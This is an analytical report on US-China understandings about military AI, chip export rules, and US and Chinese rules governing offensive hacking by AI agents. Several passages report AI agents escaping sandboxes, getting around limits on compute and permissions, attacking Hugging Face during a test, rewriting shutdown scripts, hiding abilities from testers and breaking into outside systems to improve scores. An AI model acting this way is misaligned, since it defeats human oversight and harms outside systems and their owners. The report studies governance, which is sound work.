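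The United States has been more open in its opposition. It argues that existing laws of war, supplemented by voluntary norms, are enough. Under Biden it promoted such norms and voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which called for a UN study but imposed no ban. Under Trump it voted against a follow-up resolution in November 2025. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

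By February 2026 neither country would endorse even a non-binding text in A Coruña, Spain. A spoken understanding nine months later is therefore more than their recent record suggested, though it is also easier to give than a signature. China had made a similar move in 2024, when it accepted wording on nuclear weapons in Lima much like the wording it had declined to endorse in Seoul two months earlier. A sentence agreed by two presidents sets no rule for anyone else and brings no pressure from other governments to go further.

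Many of those governments want much more. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called earlier in November for a ban on the use and distribution of autonomous weapons, which he considered politically unacceptable. The narrow half of Bessent's statement would allow such weapons in any action that the two countries did not consider major.

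### Competition and the chip rule

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could agree with China to limit military AI while trying to beat it in the technology. He called these "two very different" matters. He said the United States was ahead in the race and had to stay there, but that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

This is true of the race between AI labs, because OpenAI loses nothing to a Chinese rival if a general has to approve an attack, but it is much less true of the two militaries. If Liao is right that the PLA wants AI in order to act first, the militaries are competing partly on how fast they can decide, and waiting for a human slows them down. Each side would have to trust the other to keep humans involved once a war began, and neither could check. Nuclear launch is easier to separate from competition, because neither country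 gains much from a machine that can start a nuclear war on its own.

Bessent's other argument was weaker. According to Frudd, he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier. But American models carried out the best-documented attacks of the previous fourteen months. Claude was used in the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Staying at the frontier may well help American defenders, but a frontier lab's test led to the Hugging Face attack.

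Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips had been renting them remotely, in data centres abroad. The new rule is meant to stop this. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, it requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and took effect on the day of the meeting.

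The rule matters for agents as well as for training models, because running thousands of agents at once takes a great deal of computing power. If it works, it will limit how many agents Chinese companies can run on American hardware abroad, though not on chips they already own or make themselves. The limit applies regardless of what the agents do, whether that is booking trains or breaking into networks.

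The rule was formally the Commerce Department's, but Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent, who was in charge of AI talks with China, was thus also helping to restrict its access to computing power. The week before, he had complained that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was delaying restrictions on certain Nvidia exports. On CNBC he played down the disagreement and said he expected the government to cut off remote access. China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Bessent said it was ordering few because it wanted to build its own.

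China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Two days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent escalation and manage differences they could not yet resolve. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the trip, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." After the trip, he said he wanted China to get only "older chips", and he told Fox News that sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might be possible in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

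Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the prospects for talks on AI safety had probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see the fight inside the US government and did not know whom it could talk to. Bessent's part in the chip rule makes that problem worse for the AI Dialogue, because China has to talk to him about safety and he is also one of the people it has to persuade about chips.

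### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for it. The easiest agreement would be to publish the sentence Bessent describes in both countries' readouts, the method Biden and Xi used in Lima. That would raise the understanding to grade 4 and show which of its two halves China accepts.

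Most of the known preparations concern trade. By the Shenzhen meeting, the two countries had agreed in principle to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods but had not set a starting date. Their wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's government before Miami to stop further export controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets in January, because Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter controls on AI chips.

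## What US rules allow in the offensive use of agents

American officers and spies will still work under American rules whatever Trump and Xi agree in Miami. Offensive use of agents means using them to break into, spy on, disrupt or physically attack an opponent. The US rules put guardrails on this use for armed drones but almost none for hacking, although critics sometimes claim there are none at all. Several laws settle who must approve a cyber operation and who must be told afterwards, but the published rules barely limit what an agent may do by itself once a person has approved the operation.

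### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

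The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". CNAS (2023) noted in an annotated edition that this wording had not changed since 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update a missed chance to clear up the ambiguity. American diplomats told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the word was deliberately flexible, and that judgment did not require manual control of the weapon. An officer who understands a drone, chooses the road and time, and launches it to find and attack fuel trucks may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if the software selects which truck to attack.

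Other parts of the directive are stricter. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. These requirements limit a machine's autonomy and would apply to an agent that steered armed drones.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must also review and approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, where people would be too slow to respond. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A provision drafted for the US Code, included in the Emerging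 Technology Observatory's collection of AI legislation, gives the secretary 30 days to tell Congress about a waiver. The review has no list of forbidden weapons, so any weapon the three officials approve can go ahead.

The directive does not apply to hacking. It covers "non-kinetic" force in general, but the first item on its list of exclusions is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as DefenseScoop (2023), a US defence technology site, noted when the update appeared. The 2012 version had a similar exclusion, so its drafters almost certainly did not have today's agents in mind. The result is still odd, because three senior officials must approve a system in which a model steers an armed drone to an airfield, but the directive does not apply if the same model breaks into the airfield's fuel computers.

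The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there is no public sign of a revised text, so the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can check.

Observers expected the update to loosen the directive. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was worried a hurried revision would cut testing or curtail commanders' judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update might radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. The memorandum gives some reason for concern, because it calls for systems that respect the chain of command but never uses the phrase "human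 judgment". An analysis in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, proposed the more modest step of tightening definitions, since people now use "autonomous weapons" and "agentic warfare" almost interchangeably.

### Who approves a cyber operation

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the weapon. An attacker must aim at military targets, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The Pentagon reads these duties as falling on people, not machines. They still restrict autonomy indirectly, because a commander who cannot predict what a swarm will do in a hospital's network cannot judge the likely harm. But these rules govern attacks during an armed conflict, and what the United States and China do to each other is mostly peacetime spying, such as copying a ministry's mail, and planting code that lies dormant. The spying is not an attack in the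 legal sense, and on most readings neither is planting the code.

The most important rule for military hacking is NSPM-13, a classified memorandum from Trump's first term. It let the president delegate the approval of many offensive cyber operations to the defense secretary. The Biden administration later revised the process. Nobody outside government can be certain that the classified rules contain no limit on agents.

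Public statutes require the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Whether an operation is sensitive depends on factors such as the estimated collateral damage and the chances of political retaliation and of the victim noticing. The Pentagon must also report the results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons. Neither duty depends on how much of the work a machine does. A careful planner would estimate a higher risk of collateral damage for agents than for a human team, which might bring more operations under the notice rule, but Congress would be notified only after they had started.

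Covert action law covers operations through which the government intends to influence events abroad without acknowledging its role. The president must personally find, in writing, that the action serves an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security, and the congressional intelligence committees must be told. One finding can cover a programme that runs for years, and it need not mention AI. The law exempts spying and traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress classified clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities.

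Suppose the United States wants to put 200 agents inside the computers that schedule fuel for China's navy. If US Cyber Command sends them to corrupt the schedules, the defense secretary or a commander with delegated authority approves the operation, lawyers review the plan, and Congress probably gets notice. If the CIA does it, the president signs a finding. If the NSA only wants to read the schedules, it needs neither the military approval nor a finding, because that is intelligence collection, which has its own rules, written largely to protect Americans' privacy. All three routes require a person's approval at the start, but no published rule on any of them settles whether a person must also approve each later break-in, or the agents' choice to move on from the fuel depot to the port next door.

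### Nuclear weapons and the memorandum of 2024

The clearest limit on autonomy in US law applies only to nuclear weapons. The defence law for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring people to take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons.

The rule that came closest to regulating offensive agents is no longer in force. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 with a framework for how the military and intelligence agencies could use AI. The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from nuclear decisions. It listed others as high-impact, including malicious software that would let an AI rewrite code without human oversight, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. Agencies could deploy such software, but they had to assess the risks, test it and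 arrange for human oversight, unless a senior official waived these requirements.

NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". EPIC, a US privacy group, said the new memorandum removed guardrails on AI (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The memorandum ordered a replacement policy on governing AI within 90 days, along with a classified annex. There is no public sign that either restores the passage on malicious software.

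EPIC's title is too sweeping, though, because NSPM-11 has a requirement that applies to hacking. It requires all AI adopted by the military and intelligence agencies to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. The requirement does not exclude cyberspace, so a swarm that its operators could neither watch nor stop would violate it. However, the memorandum does not specify how often operators must check a system, nobody can enforce it in court, and its main instruction to the same agencies is to adopt AI faster.

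| Rule | Does it cover hacking by agents? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Autonomy and approval, for weapons only |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, for attacks in an armed conflict | Targets and harm; autonomy indirectly |
| Rules for military cyber operations | Yes | Approval and reporting, in the published parts |
| Covert action law | Yes, except for spying and military operations | Approval and reporting |
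| Nuclear policy in the 2025 defence law | No | Autonomy, for nuclear use only |
| 2024 AI framework | It did until June 2026 | Required oversight and testing; now rescinded |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Autonomy, loosely: people must be able to monitor and correct the system |

### The push to use agents

The administration wants more offensive operations and more AI in them. The first pillar of its 2026 cyber strategy is to "shape adversary behavior" through attack as well as defence. The strategy sets out aims and leaves the conditions for using agents to other documents. The published rules would not require a human to approve each step if the NSA used Mythos, which it was trying out in the spring, to get into Chinese networks.

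The Pentagon had set the pace in January. Three memoranda and a speech by Hegseth laid out an "AI-first" programme at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). (The administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.)

In April the Joint Staff approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and future practice as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls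 for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine passage is in a chapter about the future, so both statements can be true. Doctrine guides officers but does not authorize weapons, so Directive 3000.09 would still apply to a system that fired. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders information faster, with human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. An agent that only recommends targets is probably not a weapon system, in which case the directive does not cover it.

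Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, but so far it is a plan with a small staff. Owen West has taken leave from running the Pentagon's innovation unit to lead the preparations, known as Project Agincourt.

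*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, West's team must propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and the command should begin to operate by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that creating such a command requires a law. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, written by lawyers for the National Law Review, says instead that the president can create it and notify Congress within 60 days. This is probably right, since Trump re-established Space Command that way in 2019. The lawyers add that the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, and that the Senate must confirm the commander. Support in Congress is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

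The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. It does not mention hacking, which stays with Cyber Command. So the command would mainly use weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers. The directive currently requires a fresh review when a weapon's algorithms or targets change substantially. The senior review was built for a few costly systems and will be strained if hundreds of cheap ones arrive with new software every month.

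### The dispute with Anthropic

Some limits on military AI came from companies' contracts. Anthropic did not allow its models to run fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop the two restrictions. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whom a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. By June the two sides were fighting in two courts, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

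The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should determine what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own prohibitions. Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to select and kill targets without a person involved, so limiting this use protects soldiers as well as civilians. The Pentagon has a point about who should decide, but "any lawful purpose" refers back to rules that leave the question of autonomy mostly open, which weakens its argument.

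In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed cyber operations among the work Claude already did for the Pentagon. The dispute did not concern hacking, and neither of the company's two exceptions would stop an American agency from running a campaign like the Chinese one of 2025.

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. With some exceptions, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted in ways inconsistent with the memorandum. Barring companies from disabling a system makes sense for a soldier under fire, but it also means that only the agency itself could stop its agents if they went wrong. A company could not stop them by closing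 accounts, as Anthropic did to end the 2025 espionage campaign.

### Kelly's bills and the executive order

The Anthropic dispute prompted several bills. Five senators introduced proposals on military AI in May and June 2026, according to a comparison in Just Security. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two of them. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, published by his office, presents both.

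The first, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Commanders would have to be able to understand, supervise and stop a weapon, and the Pentagon's chief tester would have to certify weapons that can select and attack targets without supervision. Many of these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" or "when appropriate given system design". The bill defines the use of force as "kinetic", or physical, force, so its main requirement would not cover an agent that blacked out a city through a cyberattack.

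Two smaller provisions of the bill might apply to agents used in cyber operations. One calls for ethical and legal principles that identify unlawful uses of any military AI. The other would set up a central record of failures, modelled on aviation safety reporting, that covers AI capabilities as well as weapons. If a Cyber Command agent entered the wrong network, its operators might have to report the failure to that record. The record would be useful to whoever answers the incident channel with China, although most of its contents would be secret.

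Kelly's second bill, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, has a Republican co-sponsor, Tom Cotton. It would have the Pentagon study whether troops lose skills as they rely on AI and how they would manage if the systems failed, but it would impose no restrictions.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up the first bill's central idea in June. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the committee adopted Kelly's measure, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the committee's text to another Democratic bill, by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would require manual overrides and records of how a system chose its targets, and would forbid outright letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also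 direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft's other main ban is on applying lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. This ban would write that undefined phrase from 2012 into law, but it would rarely apply to hacking, which seldom involves lethal force.

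A bipartisan House bill from July has a similar gap. It would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of AI and, for five years, a check of AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) supports the bill's aim but argues that control involves more than "who clicks last", a point that also applies to an operator watching 200 agents.

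Only Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, plainly covers offensive agents. It classes AI as "high-consequence" if it supports cyber operations meant or likely to have effects outside the Defense Department's own systems. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each such application in writing, after tests and a legal review, and trained operators would need a way to shut it down. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first use. AI could support or automate high-consequence work but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in the decisions. Responsible Statecraft reported that Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the bill ambitious. The bill applies only to the Defense Department, so it would not cover the CIA, and the NSA could argue that copying files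 has no "effects" and is therefore not covered.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The committee's draft is part of the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the prospects for such rules, though Trump could veto them.

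The executive order on frontier models, signed on 2 June, does not restrict offensive use either. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the order's voluntary tests of new models' hacking abilities, which concern what malicious users could do with a company's model. The tests may help American attackers, since the government learns early which models are good at breaking into systems.

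### The case for leaving agents unrestricted

Supporters of few limits on offensive agents argue that they strengthen deterrence. If China has planted code in American power grids, it may hesitate to use it only as long as the United States can respond in kind, and agents would let a small number of skilled operators threaten far more targets. This is a good argument for keeping the capability, but a weaker one against controlling it. The United States has always kept people in charge of nuclear launches, and few people think this weakens its nuclear deterrent.

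The doctrine of April 2026 relies on speed. Where AI defends a network, an attacker who waits for a person's approval may find that the AI has already closed the way in. The argument for speed is strong in defence, and the directive already exempts missile defence from its senior review for the same reason. Offensive operations, though, usually take weeks or months to prepare, and approval can add little delay. The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign approved its main steps and still lost little time. Approval becomes harder as the number of agents grows, because nobody can carefully read 1,000 requests an hour. A rule would therefore have to reserve approval for a few important steps.

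NSPM-11 asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It offers no evidence, but Washington could not verify that China does maintain such oversight either. An agency that promised to keep a person in the loop could remove that person by changing the software. Logs might record who approved what, but no intelligence service will show its logs to the other side. If the United States promised to stay out of Chinese power grids, China might not show the same restraint.

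This is the strongest objection to a limit on targets, but it mostly does not apply to limits on autonomy. Whatever China does, an agent is safer for the country that sends it if it can operate only on approved networks, keeps complete records and stops when told to. The US military likewise tests its missiles for safety whether or not China tests its own.

### The case for limits

The most concrete worry is error, which has already happened at Hugging Face. A military swarm would start with better tools than OpenAI's agents had, and with permission to break in. Defenders of the present rules can answer that agencies test their systems, and that people make such mistakes without AI. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. But NotPetya did so much harm because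 it spread without anyone deciding where it went next, and a limit on agents would restrict that ability.

The risk of escalation is harder to judge. Attacking and defending agents could react to one another faster than either government could follow, and a defender might mistake an agent's unplanned action for a decision to start a war. Governments have so far not fought over even very large intrusions, such as Salt Typhoon, which is reassuring, but people made the important choices in those operations, so the pattern may not hold for agents. Congress seems unsure too. An intelligence bill that Senator Mark Kelly worked on would commission studies of AI-on-AI attacks and of how AI might cause accidental escalation, according to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

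Offensive tools can also leak. In 2017, someone published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean and Russian hackers used one of them, EternalBlue, within months. Agents may leak less, because the model can stay on the attacker's own servers and send only commands. But an agent that must work inside a network cut off from the internet has to carry its model with it, so the victim may capture a working copy. A rule could require more senior approval for agents that carry their model.

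The last argument is that American diplomats cannot easily ask China for restraint that their own government does not practise, now that Trump has said, on the flight from Beijing, that the United States does to China what China does to it. Realists reply that China responds to interests, not good examples. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons suggests that an example can at least help, since China accepted a commitment that Washington had already made alone. Washington has made no comparable commitment on agents used for hacking that it could ask China to match.

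The arguments on both sides are easier to reconcile than they look because they concern different rules. There is a strong case against giving up whole classes of targets without some way to check on Beijing. The objections are weak when the rule would only confine agents to approved networks or require a person to trigger any destructive effect, and Gillibrand's bill shows that both requirements would fit into ordinary military procedure.

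### Writing the Shenzhen understanding into the rules

Hegseth could add Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding to Directive 3000.09 without Congress, for instance at the yearly review. Requiring human involvement in any military decision would change little for armed systems, since commanders must already be able to exercise judgment. A ban on autonomy in major military actions would be new, because the directive now allows an autonomous weapon in an action of any size if the senior officials approve it. The department would have to define "major", and the Joint Staff would have to reconcile the ban with a doctrine written in the expectation of completely autonomous systems.

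The same sentence in the same directive would not affect hacking, because the directive excludes cyberspace. The department would have to delete that exclusion or also write the rule into its policy on cyber operations. A person would then have to make the decision to trigger a blackout. Agents could probably still find a way in, plant the code and keep it hidden on their own, since either government can call those steps preparation. The NSA would have to work out whether its spying counted as a military decision, but the CIA would not be affected because it is not part of the military.

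It would also matter to China which document contained the rule. Chinese officials can read Directive 3000.09 on the Pentagon's website and hold Washington to it, but they would never see a rule in a classified policy on cyber operations.

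## What China's rules and military policy say about agents

China has published more than the United States about how companies should control their agents, and much less about how its soldiers and spies may use them. No published Chinese rule stops the state from using agents to hack.

### Rules for companies

On 8 May 2026, less than a week before Trump arrived in Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has a full translation. The policy sorts decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those an agent may make by itself. Users must be able to find out about the decisions an agent makes by itself and must have the final say over them. For example,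 an agent that books trains might compare prices by itself but need the user's permission to pay.

Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. The policy lists "loss of operational control" among the security risks, along with poisoned data and software flaws. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require testing or recalls. Makers of office and entertainment agents mostly assess themselves.

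Much of the document promotes wider use of agents. According to the government's website, gov.cn, it includes 19 typical applications, from scientific research to social governance. About two weeks earlier, Beijing had blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive.

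In May, many Chinese experts thought Americans exaggerated the danger of runaway agents. According to Geopolitechs, they argued that people could always cap an agent's computing power and spending, limit its permissions or switch it off. In July, OpenAI's agents got around several such limits.

### The regulator's warning and the September framework

The tone changed after the summer's incidents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told reporters that the risk of extreme loss of control required "high vigilance". Wang cited recent cases at several large technology companies in which agents under test had escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and attacked real systems outside. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists all the dangers Wang described.

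Wang also worried about agents that obey the wrong person. OpenClaw, an agent program that became very popular early in the year, can run commands and open files across a user's whole computer, so an attacker who takes it over can do the same.

Two weeks later, China published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote under the CAC's guidance. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and lists runaway behaviour by agents as a prominent risk. One passage describes models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. The passage names no company, but the last example closely fits the attack on Hugging Face.

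The framework separates attacks that people order from attacks that agents start themselves. In the second kind, an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules, forms its own intention to attack and carries the attack out, possibly causing widespread damage without warning. American diplomats could use this definition almost unchanged in the incident channel, since it depends on what the agent was asked to do and not on how much harm it caused. Usually, though, only the sender would know what the agent was asked to do.

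An appendix sets out how organisations should manage agents. The South Korean news site OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system: each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky operations, and the organisation cancels an agent's credentials when retiring it. If companies kept records of these steps, it would be much easier to trace an intrusion to its source.

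None of this is compulsory. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies. But China is drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 3 November the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Neither announcement settled the details that will determine how much these measures restrict agents.

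### Position papers on military AI

China has made its policy on military AI public mainly through papers its diplomats wrote for the United Nations. In December 2021 it asked all countries, and major powers in particular, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also wanted weapons to stay under human control and people to be able to suspend them at any time. Biden and Xi used much the same words about prudence in Lima three years later, so that part of the Lima statement required no concession from Beijing.

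A second paper, from July 2022, divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable". The unacceptable ones have the traits China listed in 2018, such as killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them and they comply with the laws of war. The Chinese position thus depends mainly on whether people can stop a weapon, whereas the American directive calls for human judgment over the use of force.

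Neither approach covers hacking. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon includes only lethal weapons, so it excludes an agent that copies a ministry's email.

Chinese diplomats still argue for restraint in general terms. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy UN ambassador, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to NDTV's *Explained*.

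### Faster command

The PLA has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, plan operations and coordinate forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as "on the horizon". The Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would search large amounts of data for weak points in an opponent's forces and help commanders strike them quickly.

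The PLA has its own reasons for wanting software that proposes plans. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and Chinese military writers have complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot, among other things, judge a situation or make an operational decision. Such software could make up for weak staff work. But a rule requiring an officer to approve the plan would give little protection if that officer cannot judge the situation well enough to evaluate the plan.

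It is unclear how far the plans have progressed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a system on a DeepSeek model that they said could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This shows what Chinese researchers are trying to sell or demonstrate, but not that any PLA headquarters relies on the system.

The Communist Party, however, insists on commanding the army and keeps political officers alongside its commanders, so it has good reason to be wary of a machine that starts operations by itself. This wariness probably matters most for nuclear weapons and large offensives. It is likely to matter much less for cyber operations, where an agent's small steps are secret and easy to deny.

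### Does any Chinese rule restrict hacking by the state?

The May policy comes closest. It calls for preventing the use of agents for automated attacks, but lists such attacks with fraud, privacy violations and "other illegal or criminal activities". An intrusion ordered by the Chinese state is not a crime under Chinese law.

| Chinese text | Binding? | What it covers | Does it limit hacking by the state? |
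|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy on agents, May 2026 | Sets tasks for agencies and companies | User's final say; detecting and blocking bad behaviour; criminal misuse | No |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Runaway agents, attacks that agents start, identity and permissions | No |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety | Would be; still a draft | Safety of agents as products | Unlikely |
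| Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Bans illegal intrusion into networks | No, if the state authorises it |
| UN papers of 2021 and 2022 | No | Weapons, which people must be able to stop | No |

The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. The National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies use "necessary" means in their work at home and abroad. Contractors such as i-Soon, a Shanghai company, are harder to classify. Documents leaked in 2024 showed that i-Soon sold hacking services to Chinese state agencies. As a company, it would formally fall under the rules for agents, but the internet regulator is very unlikely to recall a tool that the Ministry of State Security has ordered.

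A rule in force since 2021 may even help the attackers, because it requires companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council concluded in 2023 that these reports also reach state security. If Chinese companies use agents to search their products for flaws, as Glasswing's members did with Mythos, the ministry could receive far more reports.

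China may have secret rules on agents. Outsiders do not know whether the PLA's Cyberspace Force, a separate arm since 2024, or the Ministry of State Security requires a person to approve a break-in by an agent, who that person would be, or whether either organization uses swarms of agents. People approved the main steps of the 2025 espionage campaign, but even if they worked for the Chinese state, they may have done so out of caution and not because of a rule. The American rules are also partly secret, but their titles are known and Congress is told about some operations, while China has no independent legislature to ask about them.

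### What Beijing wants from the talks

Recognition as an equal is the easiest thing for Washington to give, and some Chinese scholars think Beijing already has it. According to TNW, Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua CISS, argued in Foreign Affairs before the September summit that China now sees itself as an equal and worries less that American containment will stall it. The analysts at Fudan University wrote in May that Washington had publicly accepted China as a peer in AI for the first time. They based this on an interview in which Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". He meant to explain American strength, but the analysts took his remarks as an admission that China had become too important to leave out.

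Relief from chip controls would be a much larger concession by the United States. It was among Xi's main requests in Washington, according to Roytburg. The September framework lists export controls as a safety risk of AI because they can cut off a country's supply of chips, software and services. The two governments have agreed to exchange views on "risks" in the AI Dialogue, and China's official definition of the term includes the American chip rules.

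Under rules from January 2026, sellers must route certain chips through the United States for testing and give part of the revenue to the American government. The Fudan analysts doubt that China will accept relief on these terms in place of ordinary market access. China's need for relief is also shrinking, since Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 per cent of AI chip shipments within China in 2025.

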